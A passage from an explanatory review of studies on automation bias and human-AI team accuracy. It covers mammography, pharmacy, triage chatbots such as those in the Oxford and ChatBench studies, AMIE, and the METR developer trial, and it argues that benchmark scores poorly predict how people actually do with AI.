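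*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a newer British study, tested a real AI product. Ten readers from the national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers' median detection rate for those cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

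The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 images that the AI had wrongly marked as suspicious, the readers correctly cleared 21% without AI and 39% with it. This is hard to explain if automation bias simply means that readers copy whatever the AI indicates. Readers may have become more reluctant to call women back in the second round, which would reduce both their false alarms and the number of cancers they detected. Eye tracking gives some support to the idea that the AI reduced their attention, since they made slightly fewer fixations per second with AI on the cancers it had missed (0.44 against 0.47).

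AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers advise manufacturers to focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms, and to do so without adding prompts. Cases with four or more prompts took a median of 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none.

Experience doesn't consistently protect people from accepting an AI's mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. But in the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists got most images wrong when the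 AI's suggestion was wrong. These studies are too small and too different to show how much experience a person needs to catch an AI's mistakes.

People may also be responding to advice in general rather than to automation. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as an AI's. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate under either label. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were better at overturning a wrong first opinion from an AI than one from a colleague, with about twice the odds of a correct final decision. A hospital that adds a second human reader to catch the AI's mistakes should therefore test that arrangement too.

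### The pharmacist trial

Lester and colleagues recruited 30 American pharmacists, who compared photographs of filled bottles with reference images and accepted or rejected each one. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles without AI and 100 with it. For 15 of them, the AI showed only whether the imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other 15 also saw a histogram of the AI's confidence. The table gives the share of correct decisions:

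| Pills in the bottle | AI's advice | No AI | AI only | AI with confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Reject (right) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong | Accept (wrong) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right | Accept (right) | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right | Reject (wrong) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The figures without AI come from a different set of photographs, so small differences from them mean little. But with the AI that had no histogram, pharmacists clearly did better than they did without AI when its advice was right, and its false alarms led them to reject many correctly filled bottles.

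Lester and colleagues conclude that the confidence display protected against the most dangerous mistake, approving the wrong pills. But each pharmacist saw only two such bottles. With 15 pharmacists in each group, the difference between 83.3% and 76.7% is two decisions, 25 out of 30 versus 23 out of 30. The first row provides better evidence for the display, because each group made 330 decisions and the pharmacists with the histogram caught more of the wrong pills.

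However, pharmacists who saw the display also rejected more correctly filled bottles that the AI had told them to accept. Across all the right advice, k was about 97% without the display and 95% with it. Across all the wrong advice, c was 81% without it and 86% with it. At the AI's real accuracy of 98.5%, those rates would give a team accuracy of about 97.0% without the display and 94.5% with it. This is a rough calculation, because pharmacists would probably behave differently if errors were so rare. A pharmacy might reasonably want the display anyway, since the wrong drug could kill someone and an unnecessary recheck takes only a little time.

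The trial also shows why measuring trust is a poor substitute for measuring reliance. The confidence display increased the pharmacists' trust in the AI, but those who saw it were less likely to accept a bottle on the AI's advice.

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analysed eye movements from the same trial. Pharmacists looked at the photograph of the filled bottle for a median of 1.30 seconds when the advice was wrong and 0.81 seconds when it was right. They may have sensed that something was wrong. But the pills the AI got wrong were probably also harder for people to tell apart, so the longer look is not clear evidence that the pharmacists were checking the advice.

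### Explanations and citations

A common remedy for over-reliance is to have the AI give its reasons, but this works only if people can use the reasons to check the answer. A nurse who has just heard the patient mention chest pain can spot the mistake in "Level 4 because the patient has no chest pain", but has nothing to check in "Level 4 because the overall pattern suggests low risk". This fits the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, which found that explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

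In medicine, checking an AI's answers is often hard. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which a language model's explanations made doctors more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who received a misleading answer from a model usually failed to improve their diagnosis, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect.

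Citations may make people more likely to accept an AI's answer, even when it is wrong. Chanda and colleagues asked doctors whether each text cited by the AI system CORA supported its answer. When CORA was right, doctors who had been wrong switched to its answer 76.9% of the time if they judged at least one citation supportive, and 34.0% of the time if they judged none supportive. When CORA was wrong, doctors who had been right kept their answer in 8 of 23 cases where they judged at least one citation supportive, and in 23 of 25 cases where they judged none supportive.

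The doctors had some reason to be persuaded by the citations. On the questions that three doctors rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supportive citation and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But the researchers didn't vary the citations at random, and a doctor who was already wavering may have been more inclined both to see a citation as supportive and to switch. To settle whether the citations caused doctors to switch, testers could pair the same wrong answer with a citation that is merely on the right topic, one that contradicts the answer, or none at all.

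### Confidence displays and better screens

A confidence display can help only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. If the triage assistant is 95% confident in both its right and its wrong answers, the figure will reassure nurses even when the answer is wrong. Testers can check for this with a benchmark before any nurse takes part.

Even when an AI shows that it is unsure, people may not catch its mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test using 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Some participants were shown the AI's two most likely answers. This made them much more accurate on the 46 questions the AI had got right, but did not meaningfully help on the 76 it had got wrong. People are most needed on low-confidence questions, because the AI is so often wrong about them.

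A redesigned screen can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. The researchers designed a screen that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully. They would probably have rated the new design higher on a satisfaction questionnaire.

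### Deciding first

Testers can also ask people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design step that makes people think for themselves. Such steps have reduced over-reliance in experiments, but it is less clear whether they improve decisions overall. Kim and colleagues describe two studies with opposite results. In one, doctors diagnosed more accurately when they saw the advice after making their own diagnosis. In the other, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the AI's findings first. The radiologists who decided first rarely changed their minds and thought the AI less useful.

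The team accuracy formula shows how deciding first can lower nurses' accuracy. Suppose deciding first raises the share of the 95%-accurate assistant's mistakes that nurses catch from 30% to 50%. That adds one percentage point to their accuracy (0.05 × 0.20). If it also makes them stick to their own wrong answers, so that k falls from 98% to 96%, they lose 1.9 points (0.95 × 0.02). The same drop in k lowers their accuracy more when the AI is more accurate. Deciding first could still save lives if the additional mistakes nurses caught involved heart attacks and the additional good advice they rejected concerned sprains.

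Deciding first also takes time. Showing the AI's advice only when it disagrees with the person's decision can save some of it. Kim and colleagues tested this with 50 pharmacists, who rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100 after every bottle. When the AI wrongly challenged a correct decision, trust fell by about two points more than when the pharmacists had seen the same kind of bad advice from the start. The difference is small, but people could learn to dismiss the AI's challenges if they repeatedly see false ones. This approach also can't help when the AI and the pharmacist make the same mistake.

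### Why one session can mislead

Nearly all these experiments lasted one or two sessions, but a nurse may use the triage assistant for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of people working with algorithms. Only 51, or 18.6%, dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they use the algorithm more.

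Wang and Baiocchi define four effects. Suppose a hospital randomly assigns nurses to different histories with the assistant, and compares them in the same week, six months into a trial:

| Before this week | This week | Correct levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never had the assistant | Without it | 88% |
| Never had the assistant | With it | 94% |
| Always had the assistant | With it | 91% |
| Always had the assistant | Without it | 85% |

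The immediate effect is the gain for nurses who use the assistant for the first time, here 94 − 88 = 6 points. The habituation effect is the difference that earlier use makes to nurses who have the assistant now, 91 − 94 = −3 points. These two add up to the global effect, the hospital's gain from permanent use, 91 − 88 = 3 points. The skilling effect is the difference between nurses who lose the assistant and those who never had it, 85 − 88 = −3 points. A negative figure means they have lost skill. A one-session test would measure only the immediate effect, which here is twice the lasting benefit.

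Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge trial" to estimate all four effects. Some participants always have the algorithm, some never do, some start using it at different times, and some start with it and lose it at different times. In their simulations of growing automation bias, this design estimated the global effect more accurately than a simpler design only when the trial had more than about 175 participants if past use had a strong influence, or more than about 3,700 if the influence was weak.

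In the simpler design, testers decide at random for each patient whether the nurse sees the assistant's advice. Nurses who see it for only half of their patients get less used to it than they would if they always saw it. Using the assistant may also change how nurses work without it, and then the patients without advice don't show how nurses would work if they had never used it.

Over time, people may agree with an AI more and more, whether or not it is right. They may instead start to ignore it after seeing it fail, which is known as alert fatigue, or gradually learn when to believe it. Average accuracy does not distinguish these patterns well. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time on a yes-or-no decision. If people agree with it 80% of the time regardless of whether it is right, they are correct in 77% of cases and catch 20% of its mistakes. If their agreement rises to 98%, they are correct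 in 93.2% of cases but catch only 2% of its mistakes. A trial that reported only accuracy would show a large improvement, even though people had almost stopped catching the AI's mistakes.

Wang and Baiocchi's work is theory and simulation, so it can't show which of these habits nurses would develop. They also assume an algorithm that stays the same and gives a single recommendation, which excludes most chatbots. A hospital could get some evidence by repeating a short seeded-error test, with invented patients, after one week, three months and a year. Each round would need new cases of similar difficulty, and a few nurses who had not yet used the assistant, to show whether a falling catch rate came from habit or from harder cases.

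## Do benchmark scores predict how the public does with the same model?

Unlike a nurse, a person at home with a bad headache may not know which symptoms matter, and a chatbot can only work with what that person types. If a model's benchmark score predicted how well such people do with it, developers could test the model without recruiting them. Two large experiments have checked this by giving the same tasks to models alone and to members of the public using those models. One concerned medical advice and the other exam questions.

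### The Oxford study

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested 1,298 adults in the UK on ten medical scenarios. Three doctors wrote the scenarios, mixing the symptoms with details of the patient's life and medical history. In one, a 20-year-old engineering student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed unanimously on the best course of action for each scenario, using a five-point scale: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms in each scenario.

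Participants imagined being the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each person answered one or two scenarios, for 600 answers per group. The researchers counted the conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

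The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models, 60 times per model:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using any one of the three | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | About 43% |

Heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* gives the control group's figure for conditions. On average, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, so people using them did at least 60 percentage points worse. They also did worse than the control group, who had no chatbot. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), and they were more likely to name one of the serious "red flag" conditions.

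None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in choosing the correct course of action. Overall, people chose correctly 43% of the time, about twice as often as random guessing would, and all four groups tended to underestimate the urgency. The study shows that people did better without the chatbots at naming conditions, but not at deciding what to do, so it only partly supports the conclusion in Oxford's summary that "people are better off using online searches or their own judgment". Deciding what to do matters more for safety, because if someone with bleeding on the brain goes to the emergency department believing it is a migraine, the doctors there can still find the bleed.

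The gap between models and users was also much smaller for choosing a course of action, because the models averaged only 56.3% when working alone. Llama 3's score was not significantly higher than that of the people using it. A developer who had benchmarked the models on choosing a course of action, as well as on naming conditions, would have seen this weakness before recruiting participants.

### How a 95% model became a 34% chatbot

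A model that receives the whole scenario is like a chatbot whose user reports every relevant detail and then copies down its answer. Real conversations fell short of this in two ways.

First, the chatbots often didn't suggest a relevant condition. GPT-4o mentioned one in 65.7% of conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. Command R+ was the weakest model when tested alone but had the highest figure here. Each figure has a margin of error of about six points, so the order could be due to chance.

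To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a vague worry and a usable clinical description the "preformulation gap". Benchmark questions don't have this gap, because a doctor has already written the description.

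The chatbots also made mistakes. Two of them gave a correct answer first, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details. Two others focused too much on a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a chatbot recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

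Second, people's choices among the chatbots' suggestions were little better than random. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were relevant. One participant explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Out of every 100 answers, the models alone would have got about 95 right, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69, and no more than 34 of the final answers included one. The second drop, from 69 to 34, was at least as large as the first, and the two need different remedies. A chatbot that asked better questions would help with the first. A shorter list of possible conditions might help with the second, as might a clear statement of which one is the most dangerous and what would rule it out.

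Thirty transcripts are enough to identify these failures but not to estimate how common each one is. In some of the transcripts, participants noticed that the chatbot had gone wrong and corrected it.

### The matching exam questions

Developers often cite results on MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected the 236 MedQA questions that involved conditions from their scenarios. They then compared each model's score on these questions with the results of the people who used that model, making 30 comparisons across three models and ten scenarios.

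The models scored higher on MedQA than their users did at naming conditions in all 30 cases, and higher than their users did at choosing a course of action in 26. The models mostly reached the pass mark for human candidates, about 60%. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

An exam score that was always 40 points too high would still be useful, because a developer could subtract 40. But the researchers found that the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated, so a high exam score on a condition said little about whether the public would cope with it. This part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The 236 questions work out at about 24 per scenario, and a score of 80% on 24 questions has a margin of error of about ±16 points. With so much noise, a moderate correlation would be hard to see.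 The study shows convincingly that a good exam score doesn't guarantee good results with users. It is less convincing as proof that exam scores carry no information about them. (Language models playing the patients were poor predictors too.)

### ChatBench

MedQA questions and home scenarios are different tasks, so some of the gap in scores may come from the tasks rather than the users. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) removed that difference by giving people the benchmark questions themselves. After excluding items that reviewers had found faulty, they took 396 questions on physics, moral reasoning and three levels of mathematics from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test.

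In the main study, 650 people recruited online each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, which ran on either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Participants earned $5, plus 10 cents for each correct answer. Some could go straight to the chatbot, while others first had to answer each question by themselves. People could word their messages however they liked.

The researchers also ran each model alone, 50 times per question, in two main formats. In the letter-only format, which many public rankings use, the model was given five solved examples and had to reply with a single letter. In the free-text format, it was given the question and the options without further instructions, and a second model identified the answer in its reply.

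The letter-only scores differed from user-AI accuracy, the share of correct answers from people using the model, by an average of 21 percentage points across the ten combinations of model and subject. Free-text scores were closer, differing by an average of 10 points, probably because free text lets a model write out its working, as chatbots do for their users. GPT-4o scores only 48% on high-school maths in one public ranking that uses the letter-only format. A developer can roughly halve the gap by letting the model answer as it would in a chat, which doesn't require recruiting anyone.

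An error of 10 points is still large when a developer is choosing between models. The predictions were also poor for individual questions. The correlation between free-text accuracy and user-AI accuracy was 0.45 when people went straight to the chatbot and 0.46 when they answered before using it. A correlation of 0.45 means that the model's own results accounted for about a fifth of the variation between questions. If people had reproduced what the model did alone, the correlation would have been about 0.9, even with the small number of people who answered each question. Adding people's accuracy without AI to the prediction raised the correlation to only 0.63 for those who went straight to the chatbot and 0.55 for those who answered first.

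### Why people and benchmarks diverged

Chang and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the conversations. Only 34% followed the pattern implied by a benchmark, in which the user enters the question almost word for word and submits the model's answer.

The researchers examined questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly all 50 times by itself. In more than 300 conversations about these questions, the user still ended up with the wrong answer. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of those conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong one in 21%. Most often, the user had asked a related but different question, for instance by leaving out a fact that a maths problem needed. Most of these failures therefore happened without the user ever seeing the right answer, whereas in the Oxford study at least half of the loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. One likely reason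 is that the exam questions listed four options with one right answer, which made a clear reply easy to use, while participants in the Oxford study had to choose from an open list of diseases.

People sometimes reached the right answer on questions that the model they were using got right less than 10% of the time alone. In nearly half of these conversations, the model had given the right answer, which suggests that the user's wording helped. In others, the user overruled the model's mistake, especially often with Llama. People using GPT-4o did worse than the model alone on 57% of questions and better on 15%. People using Llama did worse than the model alone on 39% and better on 44%.

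As a result, the two models looked much more alike in use. GPT-4o beat Llama by an average of 25 points when the models worked alone, but by only 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and by 5 among those who answered first. The formula for team accuracy, T = a·k + (1−a)·c, helps to explain this, with k and c now standing for people's accuracy on the questions the model gets right and wrong by itself. If k and c are the same for both models, the gap between the two groups of users is

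T₁ − T₂ = (a₁ − a₂)(k − c)

If people always copied the model's answer, k would be 1, c would be 0, and the whole 25-point gap would remain. If they instead got 76% of the questions the model answered correctly right and 40% of the others, k − c would be 0.36 and the gap would shrink to 9 points. The gap shrinks whenever people miss some questions the model got right or correct some of its errors. People who answer first do more of their own thinking, which is consistent with the smaller gap in that group.

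A company deciding whether to pay for the larger model would need to know about the 9 points rather than the 25, and might reasonably prefer a small model that runs on a phone. But the better model did score higher on the benchmark, and a comparison of two models can't show how often the order would change when the public uses them.

ChatBench also gives a more favourable picture of chatbots than the Oxford study does. When people answered first and then used the chatbot, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. The two studies' results are compatible because ChatBench compared using the chatbot with having no help, while the Oxford control group could use the internet.

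### Role-play, paid participants and old models

Participants in the Oxford study were role-playing patients, not ill themselves. A real patient who is asked whether their neck is stiff can move it to find out, but a role-player can only look for the answer in the scenario. This could make chatbots look worse than they are. On the other hand, real patients don't start with a written account of their symptoms, and some are frightened or in pain, so chatbots could do worse with them than the study suggests. It is unclear which effect is stronger.

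There is better evidence that missing information is also a problem for real patients. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026) studied 73 skin cancer patients, average age 72, as they practised dressing a mock wound. The patients could ask questions of a voice assistant operated by a researcher. Of the 160 questions that needed a reply, 67 (41.9%) depended on something the written procedure couldn't supply, such as what a patient was holding when they asked, "Is this the tape?"

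The researchers then put the same questions to seven language models. On average, 68% of the models' replies contained errors, and 55% did when the models had the full procedure and a handout on wound care. With all this material, the best model still made errors on 39% of the questions. Six of the seven models were also more likely to move on to a later step before the patient had finished the current one when they had the full procedure. Six current models still made such errors when the researchers explicitly told them not to. However, the patients could not reply to the models, so the error rates describe single answers and not the outcome of a conversation.

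A harder objection to answer is that participants in the Oxford study received £2.25 each, which gave them little reason to read a long reply carefully. The control group earned the same and did better at naming conditions, so carelessness alone can't explain the result. But it could explain part of it if a chatbot takes more effort to use well than a search engine. ChatBench paid 10 cents for each correct answer and still found large gaps, although that is a weak incentive compared with a worrying symptom.

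The most serious objection to the Oxford study is the age of the models it tested. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and models have improved considerably since then. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether their users would do better. A newer model might ask, unprompted, about symptoms that users leave out, but it is harder to say whether users would choose better among its suggestions.

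In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the Oxford researchers replied that triage studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. That reply is weak if those studies tested the models without users. The test of ChatGPT Health, for example, had no human users, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that the answer format affected results of this kind. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that GPT-5.5 gave the best answers of three models to patients' questions about breathing problems, though all three sometimes recommended too little urgency. No patients used the models in this study either, and it concludes that its results do not establish that unsupervised use is safe.

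Even a benchmark of a current model may not measure the product people use. Developers usually run benchmarks through a programming interface (API), while the public uses an app with its own hidden instructions and settings. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) ran tests such as GSM8K on models including GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that API scores did not reliably carry over to the chatbot versions.

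The closest thing to a replication with newer models is a Chinese trial that finished in July 2025. According to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025), researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology planned to enrol 6,360 people. Each participant read one of 48 short scenarios, listed up to three possible causes and chose a level of care. They then used either a search engine or DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot running the v3 or r1 model, and answered again. The researchers also tested four models alone and 33 doctors on the same scenarios. The design is stronger than Oxford's in several respects, but the entry, last updated in November 2025, contains no results.

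The trial also has a flaw that could favour the chatbot. The researchers excluded people in the DeepSeek group who finished in less than six minutes, but the cutoff for the search group was three minutes. Using a chatbot may well take longer, but if the rule removed more careless people from the DeepSeek group, those who remained would do better for reasons unrelated to DeepSeek.

### Chatbots that ask the questions

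Two studies from 2026 tested newer models with people who had medical appointments of their own, and reported encouraging results. Google researchers took part in both. Neither measured what the Oxford study measured:

| | Bean and colleagues | Visit-preparation study | AMIE clinic study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | People playing patients | People preparing for a doctor's visit | Patients with an urgent-care appointment |
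| Comparison group | Usual sources, such as web search | A plain chatbot on the same model | None |
| Main outcomes | People's own list of conditions and choice of care | How prepared people felt | Safety stops, quality of conversation, patients' and doctors' opinions |
| Diagnostic accuracy | The participants' | Not measured | The AI's |

In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) offered a chatbot to American users of Google's health app who wanted to prepare for an appointment. Every version ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only the hidden instructions differed. The control chatbot answered health questions and kept a summary. The visit-preparation agent asked about the person's situation, explained what to expect, gave health information and suggested questions for the doctor, in that order.

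In surveys after 460 conversations, 73.8% of people who had used the agent felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who had used the control chatbot. Agent users were also more likely to feel confident about what to ask (81.4% versus 67.1%). Three doctors who did not know the study's design rated 272 completed conversations. They judged 67.2% of the agent's conversations comprehensive throughout, compared with 50.6% of the control's, and found no significant difference in medical safety.

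Both chatbots would get the same score on a benchmark of Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet one left people feeling much better prepared. The developer would have to test the whole product, including its instructions, to find the difference. But people can feel prepared and still be wrong about their symptoms. Two weeks later, only 59 of the people who answered a follow-up survey had seen a doctor. Of those, about 72% in the agent group had raised the topics they had prepared, compared with 69% in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the agent works better than a search engine or a handwritten list.

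Of the 5,960 people the researchers randomly assigned, only 1,656 started a conversation, and 802 remained in the analysis after exclusions. In the end, 35% of the agent's conversations concerned a visit to a specialist, against 23% of the control's. The advantages in feeling prepared and knowing what to ask remained significant after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but the advantage in confidence about making the most of the visit did not.

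The patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with the doctors' ratings of the same conversations. Similarly, in a much smaller study, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors clearly distinguished between three chatbots' answers to patients' questions, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally well. If people can't tell a good answer from a poor one, neither a satisfaction survey nor the System Usability Scale will show whether a chatbot is safe.

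The second study tested AMIE, a Google system designed to interview patients as a doctor would. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with it up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. A doctor watched each conversation live, ready to stop it if the patient was at risk, and talked to the patient afterwards to correct any errors. The doctors never had to stop a conversation, but they stepped in three times with a clarification or correction.

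The researchers analysed the 98 patients who went on to their appointments. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final one, or something very close, in 88 cases (90%). Its first three suggestions included a match in about 75% of cases, and its first suggestion matched in 56%. Doctors who compared the lists without knowing their source rated AMIE's about as highly as the clinic doctors', but found the clinic doctors' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective. For 52 of the patients, the final diagnosis was a doctor's judgement that no test had confirmed.

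AMIE's 90% is weak evidence that asking the right questions solves the first of Oxford's two problems. The older chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, but they suggested about two conditions each, while AMIE could suggest seven. AMIE's 75% for its first three suggestions is a fairer comparison, and is not far above 69%. The cases also differed too much to attribute the remaining gap to AMIE. AMIE's real illnesses may be harder to diagnose than Oxford's invented ones, and Oxford's doctors accepted any of several conditions as correct.

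The study didn't test the second problem. Clinic staff had already decided that the patients did not need emergency care, and every patient was about to see a doctor, who received AMIE's summary. Nobody recorded what the patients thought was wrong, or where they would have gone for help based on AMIE's advice. To find out, testers could randomly assign people who have just fallen ill, and have not yet contacted a clinic, to AMIE, an ordinary chatbot or a search engine. They would record what each person decided to do, and then a nurse would check that the decision was safe.

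## Do benchmark scores predict how professionals do with AI?

In several experiments, professionals gained little from an AI that did well by itself, and in one they lost time. This happened even though doctors and programmers know which details to give a model and can often recognise a wrong answer, which should help them get more out of a good one than the public does. But in a large trial of breast cancer screening, radiologists with AI found more cancers and did just over half of the usual reading.

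### Radiologists reading chest X-rays

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave 227 radiologists chest X-rays of past patients. For some cases, the radiologists saw only the image. For others, they also saw an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI, a 2019 model trained on about 250,000 X-rays, used only the image. The researchers scored everyone against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

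The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.85. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers calculated that combining the AI's estimates with a radiologist's in the best possible way would give an AUC of 0.88.

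Seeing the AI's estimates moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a disease was absent and worse when it was unsure, and these effects cancelled out. Having the clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two mistakes by the radiologists, who gave the AI's estimate too little weight and treated it as independent of what they had seen themselves. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that is four times as likely in patients with the condition as in those without it. The odds rise to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. The AI then flags the same patient. If it has detected a different sign that is equally strong evidence,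 the odds rise to 16 to 9, or 64%. If it has detected the same shadow, the probability is still 31%, but a radiologist who counts the shadow twice will estimate 64%.

Double counting can make people less accurate than they were without the AI, whereas giving the AI too little weight would only have wasted some of its benefit. A hospital could not have learned about either mistake from the AUC of 0.85.

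### Doctors with GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 with 50 American doctors in late 2023. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, and the other half had only their usual resources. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and the next steps. The graders who scored the answers didn't know which group each doctor was in.

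The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate that this was 16 points above the doctors without it.

That gap is uncertain. GPT-4 gave only 18 answers, three for each of six cases, and the confidence interval for the gap runs from 2 to 30 points. The researchers had also refined the prompt, while five of the 25 doctors in the GPT-4 group had never used a language model. The scoring may have favoured the model too. Much of the score came from writing out the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and Stanford HAI's *Can AI Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy?* attributes the doctors' lower scores to less comprehensive written reasoning. A doctor with ten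 minutes per case may know why a diagnosis is unlikely but not type it out.

GPT-4 was more useful for deciding what to do next. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 doctors answered questions about tests and treatment for five cases, as researchers revealed the details of each case in stages. Doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. The same model can therefore help doctors with one task and make little difference to another.

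A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Comparing the pair with the better of the two is a demanding standard. If nurses get 88% of patients right alone, the triage assistant gets 95% right alone, and nurses using it get 94% right, that would be a loss of one point by this standard, but a gain of six points over what the hospital's nurses did before.

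### Programmers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The researchers recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

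| Estimate | Change in time when developers could use AI |
| --- | --- |
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

In the trial, a task that would have taken developers 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but afterwards they believed it had taken about 80. A company that asked its programmers whether the tool saved time would have concluded that it did, even though the trial measured a slowdown.

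The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers reported their own working times, although the researchers could examine how they had worked using screen recordings. The developers were also experts on large projects with strict standards, which left less room for AI to help. Becker and colleagues say their results don't show that AI is useless in other settings.

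Earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers 21% and 56% faster, but the tasks were artificial. In the experiment that found 56%, the programmers wrote a very basic web server, which probably resembled a lot of code in the model's training data. A test with human participants can therefore be as misleading as a benchmark if its tasks are equally tidy.

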